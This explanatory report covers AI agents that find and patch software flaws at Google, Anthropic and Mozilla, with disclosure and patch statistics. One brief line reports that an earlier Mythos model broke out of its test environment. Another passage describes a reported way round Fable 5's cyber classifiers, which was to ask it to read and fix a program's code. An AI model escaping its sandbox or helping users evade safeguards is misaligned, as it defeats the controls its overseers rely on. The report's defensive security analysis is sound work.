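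The flaw's severity is less clear. Walker calls it critical, and Google's advisory warns that attackers could use it to run their own code. SQLite's developers mention only that an attacker who can already submit any query could cause a read past the end of an array. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rates the flaw important but not critical, because the conditions for triggering it are fairly narrow. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the official catalogue entry, lists Google's own severity score as 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high but not critical. The entry also credits the discovery to a human analyst, Vlad Stolyarov, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

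Google declined to name the attackers or describe the signs its analysts had found, so outsiders cannot confirm whether anyone else knew of the flaw, how close an attack was, or how much of the search the agent did. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists a proof of concept for the flaw but no attacks. The listing would look the same whether Google acted in time or the attackers were never close to succeeding.

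If Google's account is right, defenders found a flaw that attackers knew about. But the attackers' preparations had given the defenders a clue, so the case is only weak evidence that an ordinary search would have found the flaw. The upstream fix also had to reach other products, and by October 2026 the catalogue entry listed vulnerable versions of two Siemens industrial products.

### What Big Sleep missed

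Google has not disclosed how Big Sleep is built, according to *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026). Park and Yun, researchers at the South Korean university KAIST, built a similar system called AFuzz. Its agents work out the cause of an old flaw, look for places where the same cause could produce another, and write programs to test each suspicion. AFuzz also records which ideas it has tried in which places, because similar old flaws lead to the same ideas.

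One of AFuzz's starting points was a flaw that Big Sleep had found in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. One of V8's compilers stored a count in 16 bits, too few for large counts, much as SQLite had done. AFuzz found the same mistake still present in another V8 compiler, where the code looked quite different and an attacker would have had to trigger it differently.

AFuzz ran on V8 for about a month and found 40 bugs, including three duplicates. Four were vulnerabilities for which Google paid a total of $35,000. The researchers could afford to use only about 750 of the 3,146 old flaws as starting points, so more variants may remain.

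A Google test gives some idea of how much different models' findings overlap. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) compares three models on V8, with the same number of runs each. Google's new security model found 55 confirmed issues, the ordinary version of that model found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Only the new model found 10 of its 55 issues, so at least one of the other two found each of the remaining 45. This is a large overlap, but two of the models are closely related, and the findings of attackers with different models and tools may overlap less.

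### How CodeMender checks a patch

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent that starts by looking for a flaw's root cause, which may be far from where the program crashes. In one example, the crash report showed a write past the end of a block of memory, but the actual mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements in an XML document. CodeMender found the mistake with a debugger and a code search tool, and the patch changed only a few lines.

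The agent then tests its patch. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes three common checks, which Atlantis also used: compiling the program, replaying the input that crashed it and running its existing tests. CodeMender's tools also include fuzzing and differential testing, which compares how two versions of a program behave. For the image library, ordinary photographs should look the same before and after the patch.

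A separate tool based on a language model then compares the old and new code to check whether the patch broke anything. If the tool finds a problem, CodeMender revises the patch. In 2025, human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to an open-source project.

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a similar process used by Chrome's developers. One agent writes several possible fixes, and a critic agent chooses among them and sends them back for changes, as a human reviewer would. Other agents write tests for the different systems Chrome runs on. A developer reviews the result.

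The extra checks matter because, as in DARPA's contest, many bad patches pass the common ones. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. The researchers chose flaws whose cause was outside the functions running when the program crashed. The best three agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks. Their success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and to about 50% when they also checked that the program still worked properly.

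One of the bad patches they analysed was for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler arranged some data wrongly, and another part of the program crashed when it read the data. The agent added a check where the crash occurred but did not fix the compiler. The reported crash stopped, but similar operations could still crash, and the program could silently use the wrong data.

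*CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a manual audit of 51 patches that had stopped a crash. Of these, 17 broke something the program was supposed to do, and only 17 were equivalent to the developers' own repair.

Shen and colleagues did not test CodeMender and deliberately chose hard tasks, so their results don't give its error rate. CodeMender's checks seem well chosen to catch such mistakes, but Popa and Flynn do not report how often the checks succeed. In 2025 they promised technical papers "in the coming months".

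### Removing a whole class of flaw

A patch for the caption error doesn't fix other places where the image library copies data without checking its length. CodeMender can also rewrite code so that mistakes of this kind anywhere in it no longer let an attacker take control.

Google's example is libwebp, a widely used library for compressing images. It is written in C, where a program usually refers to a block of memory by its address, with no record of the block's length. CodeMender added -fbounds-safety annotations, which tell the compiler how long each block is. The compiler can then insert checks that stop the program before it reads or writes past the end. When an annotation causes errors elsewhere in the code, CodeMender corrects them. In one case, a model acting as judge detected that a rewritten function no longer behaved as before, and CodeMender revised the function.

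Attackers had used a buffer overflow in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, to attack iPhones without any action from the user. Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have made this flaw unexploitable, along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated code. An overlong caption could still crash a protected program, but the attacker could not use it to overwrite other data. The protection covers only the parts of libwebp that CodeMender annotated and does not prevent logic errors such as a missing password check.

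Rewriting code has an important advantage over repairing flaws one at a time, because nobody has to find the flaws first. A length check, for example, blocks even overflows that only attackers know about.

Chrome's developers are applying the same idea to a much larger program. They have been replacing plain memory addresses with "spans", which also record the length of the memory, and 97% of Chrome's own code now passes the compiler's strict checks for unsafe memory access. Other changes make it harder to exploit bugs in which a program keeps using memory it has freed. The developers eventually want to rewrite code with many past flaws, such as image decoders, in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Most of Chrome is still in C++, however, and run-time checks can slow a program down. Google expects AI to speed up these projects but does not say how much of the rewriting agents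 have done.

### How much Google has found and fixed

By October 2025, CodeMender had been in development for six months, and open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes, including some for programs as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Popa and Flynn did not say how many patches the projects had rejected, or how serious the flaws were. When Google released a preview of CodeMender for business customers in July 2026, Poireault (2026) still used the early figure of 72 in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

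Google published its first list of Big Sleep findings in August 2025. The 20 vulnerabilities included flaws in the media tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. The agent had found and reproduced them without human help, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, but Google withheld the details because maintainers had not yet fixed them. Google adds later findings to a public issue tracker after disclosing them.

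Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has also used CodeMender. Some volunteer projects had complained that Google sent them reports and left them to write the fixes. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in C or C++ code, it can now pass the details to CodeMender and attach a finished patch to its private report. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says that Google engineers review the patches during the trial period, and that Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. Other projects receive patches unless they opt out. Kilian and Ingram do not report how many patches maintainers have accepted.

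| Programme | Latest figure in these announcements | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, open-source projects | 20 findings, August 2025 | None when Google published the list |
| CodeMender, open-source projects | 72 accepted fixes, October 2025 | All 72 |
| Big Sleep and CodeMender, new Chrome code | More than 20 flaws, May 2026 | All stopped before release |
| OSS-Fuzz | Tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, most found without AI agents | No figure for AI-written patches |

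The Chrome figure comes from daily checks of every change to the browser's code. These flaws, like the first SQLite find, never reached users, so outsiders have little chance of checking how serious they were.

Google's largest bug-fix totals are for Chrome as a whole. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. By the end of July they had fixed more than 1,800 in 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. AI now drafts fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities, but these totals combine results from Big Sleep and CodeMender with flaws that outside researchers reported and others found by a separate search system built in early 2026. That system found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and could have let a web page that had already taken over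 part of the browser read files on the user's computer.

Fixing flaws this quickly makes the patch gap more important. Chrome's code is public, and a change to the main code normally takes weeks to reach most users. The developers move urgent fixes into the current version sooner, and they are testing two security updates a week. They can triage a flaw, fix it, and test and release the fix in one or two days, but users may take longer than that to restart the browser. Google is working on ways to update Chrome without a full restart.

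The models behind these tools are also useful to attackers. CodeMender now writes and runs exploits in isolated test environments to check that a flaw is real. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the security model Google tested on V8, produced a completely reliable exploit for a flaw in one of Google's own services. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that that model's successor produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities as the best commercial models the Chrome team tried.

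Google therefore restricts access to its security models. In September 2026 it offered the newer one, with CodeMender, to more than 650 organisations, including governments and infrastructure operators. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) calls this early access an "adaptation window" for them to strengthen their systems before attackers gain similar capabilities. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October Google also gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon, a more powerful general model.

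## Project Glasswing: a withheld model and 38,000 candidate flaws

Anthropic began restricting a model for the same reason five months before Google offered its security model to selected defenders. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source code for flaws, and since May it has published how many of those findings reached maintainers and how many were fixed.

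The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations received access to look for flaws in their own products and the open-source code they depend on. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

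Cash therefore made up less than 4% of the total. Credits pay for searches and can help with writing patches, but they don't pay a volunteer to review those patches.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, give the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons Anthropic limited its release. They were particularly concerned that it could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack.

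*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that produced Anthropic's 500 findings in February. Both models tried to write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

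In another test, the researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on another machine overnight, and had a working exploit by morning.

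Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at writing patches. If they are right, a developer can't easily build a model that repairs code very well but is poor at attacking it, though it can control who uses the model and for what.

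### How the search works

To search a program for flaws, the researchers start a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet access, that holds the program and its source code. They first ask the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while the file that reads captions in the image library would get a 5 because it handles data from strangers.

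They then run many copies of the model in parallel, beginning with the highest-rated files. Each copy focuses on a different file, because otherwise the copies would keep finding the same flaw. Each is given a short prompt, essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. It reads the code for possible flaws and runs the program to test them, adding debugging output where that helps. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with a demonstration of the flaw and steps to reproduce it.

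Another copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting. This removes real flaws that would affect almost nobody. Anthropic then sends the most severe flaws to outside security firms, which reproduce the failure, assess its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By May, Anthropic had also built a harness that maps a project's code, starts the scanning agents and sorts their results, and it offered the harness to security teams on request.

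About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, produced several dozen findings for less than $20,000, or a few hundred dollars each before any human review. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

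Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000. One of the flaws found was 16 years old, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Like the CGIF flaw that Opus 4.6 found, it appeared only under a condition that ordinary files never meet, in this case a video frame divided into an extremely large number of parts. The researchers don't consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

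Both are memory errors, which the team again favoured.

### The wolfSSL certificate flaw

One of the most serious published finds was a logic error in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use to protect their connections. When a device connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a digital document signed by an authority the device trusts. The device checks the signature to confirm it has reached the real bank.

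wolfSSL was missing part of this check. OSV's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the library could accept digests that were too small. A digest is a short value computed from a document, and the authority signs the digest instead of the whole document. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The database entry rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

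This mistake would not have shown up as a crash. The February results were weak evidence about logic errors, but the newer model found at least one very serious logic error, in wolfSSL.

*ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), Anthropic's public record of the finding, shows that Anthropic found the flaw, reported it and received a reply on the same day, March 26. The developers released a patch 13 days later, on April 8, in a version that fixed 21 security problems, according to heise online's *Security vulnerability*. Anthropic published its analysis on June 2. Anthropic's staff did the triage, and the record contains no severity rating from an outside firm, but wolfSSL's developers agreed that the flaw was critical.

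The progress report gives two weeks as the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which in May meant 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported, so it leaves out the slow repairs. It also excludes the time after the upstream patch, when makers of devices that contain wolfSSL, for example, still had to install the fix.

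### From 50 partners to an application form

In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on just one of these new partners could, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people. It also planned to shift its help gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

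A week later, on June 9, Anthropic offered the partners a successor called Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company released the same underlying model to the public that day as Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable 5 and pass risky ones, including those about cyberattacks, to a weaker model. So only about two months after the launch, anyone could use a Mythos-class model, meaning one about as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but the classifiers were supposed to keep people from using those skills.

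Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone, including Glasswing's partners, but kept its other models available. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws.

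This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute, and the government's letter gave no details. But if the account is accurate, it shows how hard the classifiers' job is, because defenders make the same request every day. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

In August the company began offering the model's results without direct access to the model. Customers of its Claude Security service could have Mythos 5 search their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific product such as a patch. In the same announcement, Anthropic created the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits for open-source security.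 The fund is meant to pay for patching widely used projects, automating searches and repairs, and protecting projects against whole classes of attack. It started with a few large grants.

Since October 6, security workers have been able to apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets individuals, including open-source maintainers, apply for the lowest level with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle level is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. Glasswing's members moved to the highest level, which covers authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids. The US government helps review applications for this level, and each organisation can have at most 25 users.

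The current model is Mythos 5.2, released in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it is better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of its test environment. It scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering catalogued flaws, against 78.3% for the previous version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) read, about two thirds less than Mythos Preview's launch price of $25 seven months earlier. A volunteer maintainer who passes the checks can now use a stronger model than the one Anthropic gave to 50 organisations in April.

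### What happened to the candidates

By late May, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic has not published a total for how many of the partners' flaws have been fixed. Partners such as Mozilla and Microsoft can repair their own code without going through Anthropic, so those repairs may not appear in its counts.

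Outsiders can follow only the open-source search. Anthropic (2026) maintains a dashboard showing how many findings have reached each stage. The dashboard has changed since May, but Coopersmith (2026) copied its original wording to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The progress report contains most of the other early figures.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
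|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752, suspected serious flaws only | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587, suspected serious flaws only | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The candidates include every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produced. By November, outside firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers had received reports on 13% of the candidates and patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. Patched flaws rose from 0.4% of all candidates in May to 1.7% in November.

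In November, 63% of the reports had skipped the outside review, so the rows don't show successive stages of a single process. Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers, sometimes at their request, and warns that these may include false positives. The other 1,862 reports had been reviewed, which leaves more than 4,000 confirmed findings that had not reached maintainers by that route. Some of those were already known or were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

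More searching adds to the backlog of unreviewed candidates. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the totals at over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviewed, and described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Less than four weeks later, there were nearly 9,000 more candidates, but only a few hundred more had been reviewed. The post also announced OSS Scanner, a service that lets projects request scans and check the findings themselves.

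Maintainers have the same problem. Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, clearing this backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. This is not a forecast, because some of the flaws may not deserve a fix and maintainers may get faster.

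### Why so few patches

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still well inside the 90-day deadline. Some maintainers had probably released fixes without announcing them, and Anthropic relied on Claude to look for these. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked the company to slow down.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic considered high or critical in severity (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 reports (2%). Many of the flaws still unfixed in May were therefore less serious, and nobody had reviewed many of these before sending them.

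The deadline now explains less of the gap between reports and patches than it did then. By November 2, every report from before May 22 was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 early reports, they would cover only 39% of them, and many of the patches must have been for later reports. This calculation is rough because Anthropic has removed some reports from its totals and there may be patches it doesn't know about. Still, overload or lack of interest probably explains more of the gap than lack of time.

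For comparison, Patrick Cornelißen of the German site KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search of open-source projects. He reports in *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) that the search has found 120 flaws in 15 projects, that he checked and reported all of them, and that 80% are now fixed. These are his own figures, and the flaws and projects may have been easier to deal with. But the figures fit the idea that maintainers fix more when they get a few well-checked reports.

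### From 6,202 suspected serious flaws to nearly 3,900

In its May progress report, Anthropic also estimated how many serious flaws the search had found. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly always from the outside firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4%, which gives about 3,870, and announced "nearly 3,900" serious flaws.

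The calculation assumes that the 4,450 unexamined candidates were as likely to be serious flaws as the examined ones. They may have been less likely, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first. If they turned out to be serious only half as often, the total would be about 2,500. But the estimate leaves out any serious flaws that the model wrongly rated as medium or low.

Later evidence suggests that 3,900 was too high. In April, reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, they had downgraded 31% of the real flaws in the larger sample to medium or low. Maintainers have been stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of one set of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same set. Maintainers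 know best how people use their software, though they have some reason to play down flaws in their own work.

### 217 fixes or 629

Patrick Garrity, who studies vulnerabilities at VulnCheck, has followed Project Glasswing since it began. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave his harshest assessment. He counted only 217 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings as fixed, 15 more than in September. On the same day, Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches.

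The two numbers come from different parts of Anthropic's site. The dashboard shows the total number of flaws known to have been patched. The ledger, where Garrity got his figure, has one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry has a status, such as "fixed" or "disclosed", which means the maintainer has received a report.

Garrity's own breakdown shows how the figures fit together. As Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports it, the 7,349 entries consist of:

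- 4,866 reported to maintainers
- 217 fixed
- 193 not yet reported
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn

The first two figures add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. So the two pages cover nearly the same set of reported flaws, and the ledger must still list as "disclosed" about 412 flaws that the dashboard counts as patched. This is most likely because Anthropic changes the public entry only after its usual wait following a patch.

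The figure of 15 new fixes in two months is therefore misleading. Garrity himself noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches while the ledger showed 202. The dashboard count has since risen by 208, or almost half, to 629. Garrity also complained that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in large batches, which makes it a poor guide to how fast maintainers are working.

VulnCheck's other evidence also suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity searched public advisories and Linux kernel changes as well as the ledger, and found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic. Some of these may come from Anthropic's other work, and an entry doesn't prove that a patch exists, but most published entries come with a patch.

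He is also wrong to describe all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public". Until the disclosure period ends, an entry doesn't reveal which project has the flaw or what kind of flaw it is.

His main complaint still holds with the corrected numbers. Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates in two months, while maintainers patched about 208 flaws. Maintainers had not replied to 1,452 of the 5,087 reports, or 29%. Slow reporting also wastes effort. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that the projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

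VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen suggests that this may explain the sharp tone. Anthropic has at least as strong an interest in presenting its model as a success.

### What counts as a true positive

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's true positive rate, the share of reviewed candidates that turn out to be real. He questions how it could rise from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November while duplicates and withdrawn findings accumulated in the ledger.

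A candidate counts as a true positive if an outside firm decides that the bug is real. It still counts if somebody had already reported it, or if the maintainer decides not to fix it, perhaps because no attacker could reach that part of the code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that duplicates are included. A growing number of duplicates therefore need not lower the true-positive rate.

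But a maintainer with limited time will care whether a report describes something new that needs fixing, and the 94.2% doesn't measure that. It also doesn't cover the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed, or the 3,225 reports that went straight to maintainers. Many of those reports seem to have been repeats. In October, Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 of them, but it later lowered the count to 3,225 because many duplicated its own findings and some were withdrawn. If most of the difference was duplicates, roughly a third of the original reports described a flaw that Anthropic had already sent to maintainers or was handling under another entry.

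Anthropic calls the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of the programme's effect than the number of true positives. Few maintainers would spend time fixing a flaw that wasn't real.

### Sealed evidence

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that outsiders could check little of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but gave no comparison to support this. Anthropic's progress report cites some outside evidence that Mythos was ahead, at least at attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

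Anthropic withholds details mainly because they could help attackers before users have installed a fix, which is the usual reason in coordinated disclosure. As of April, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model found, so Anthropic could describe very few of them.

As a partial substitute, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding in the ledger. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody can work out the text from the code. When Anthropic later publishes the full description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description has not changed since the hash was published.

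Publishing a hash prevents Anthropic from later inventing a discovery and backdating it, but it doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious. Outsiders also can't always check the hash, because they need the exact text behind it. Anthropic has published its analysis of the wolfSSL flaw but still withholds that text because it mentions other findings that are not yet public. For that flaw, the developers' patch is better evidence than the hash.

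Schneier's complaint is weaker now than in June. The dashboard lists dozens of catalogued flaws in software such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL, LibreOffice and the Linux kernel. It gives the project and severity for each, and anyone can compare the entries with the projects' own advisories. For most of the other findings, including the partners' 10,000, the public still has only Anthropic's totals.

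## Firefox and Windows: owners repairing their own code

Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Microsoft didn't have to wait for volunteers to accept patches, because both employ engineers who can change the code. Both also had early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 of the model's findings in one release. Internal Microsoft documents from a few weeks later describe a queue of repairs that would take months.

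### From 22 flaws to 271

The work on Firefox began with Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic used for its 500 findings in February. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). As a result, Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs, including 22 security flaws that it repaired in Firefox 148.

The *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), from Attack & Defense, the blog of Mozilla's application security team, says the security reports came with reproducible test cases. These are small files or web pages that make the browser fail, so an engineer can run one to confirm the flaw. Mozilla's staff then found dozens more vulnerabilities themselves.

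Mozilla had previously asked older language models, such as GPT-4, to read risky code and list possible flaws, but too many of the results were wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement since then to better models and to harnesses that let them test possible bugs. Mozilla built its harness on top of its fuzzing systems. As in Anthropic's own searches, each copy of the model takes one file. A copy that finds a possible bug has to write a test case and run it, and the harness discards whatever it can't reproduce.

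The first searches were for ways out of Firefox's sandbox. Firefox runs each website in a separate process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape from it. Fuzzers are poor at finding escapes. When looking for them, the model is allowed to rewrite only the Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox, which imitates a page that an attacker already controls.

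When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla put it into the same pipeline. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws the model had found. One was 20 years old. Another appeared only in tables with more than 65,535 rows, because Firefox stored a number in 16 bits. Big Sleep had found the same kind of mistake in SQLite.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It bases a high rating on the kind of memory error that a checking tool reports, and generally doesn't try to build an exploit. This leaves engineers more time for repairs and avoids wrongly dismissing a dangerous flaw, but it also means nobody knows how many of the 180 an attacker could have used. Most would have needed at least one other flaw to take over the browser.

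People still did much of the work. The pipeline removed duplicates of known bugs, and staff triaged the rest, tested the fixes and managed their release. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla says little about how it divided the bugs among them, except that the pipeline's builders worked closely with the engineers who received its reports. The work meant long days, according to Mozilla, and its *The zero-days are numbered* warns other teams that they may have to put everything else aside.

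In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Outsiders had reported 41 of them. Besides the 271, Mozilla's staff had found another 111, roughly a third of them (about 37) with fuzzing and other older techniques. Those 37 or so are more than Mozilla fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025.

### Mozilla's case that the flaws can run out

Mozilla concludes from this experience that software contains a limited number of flaws and that defenders are gaining the ability to find them all. Until now, it argues, attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find every one. Few people can find the flaws that fuzzing misses, and an attacker can have such an expert spend months on a single bug. If a model can cheaply find every flaw that such an expert can, defenders can find those flaws before attackers do.

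Mozilla doubts that a stronger model would find kinds of flaws that today's models and experts cannot. It has seen no flaw from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and Firefox consists of modules that people designed to be understandable. Mozilla does acknowledge the danger that programmers who rely heavily on AI may produce code too complex for people to follow.

The observation about human researchers is weaker evidence than it seems. A flaw is much easier to understand once someone has explained it, so engineers may overestimate how many they could have found. The 271 flaws are also only the ones this model found, so they are weak evidence about the ones it missed.

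Even a finite supply of flaws can last a long time if developers keep adding new ones. Mozilla planned to have the pipeline check each change as it enters the code, and has since begun checking new changes, according to Antipov (2026), *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, a Russian report on an October post by the Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley.

### The releases since April

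If Mozilla were close to finding all the flaws, later releases should need fewer fixes.

| Period or release | Security flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20 to 30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Firefox 158, October 13 | 77 |
| Firefox 159, October 27 | 167 |

Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws (eSecurity Planet, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*, 2026), and version 159 fixed 167 (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Mozilla rated 108 of those 167 flaws high and none critical (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). It reserves the critical rating for flaws that are already public or that attackers are using.

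Two changes make the October figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Mozilla now releases a new version every two weeks instead of every four, so each version contains fewer weeks of work. It also used to group many internally found bugs under one CVE entry, and three such entries in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that each internally found memory error now gets its own advisory. It doesn't give a date for the change, so the figure of 77 for version 158 may be too low.

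The two October versions together fixed at least 244 flaws, about 40% fewer than April's total but still roughly ten times the monthly rate of 2025. Smaller updates that month fixed others.

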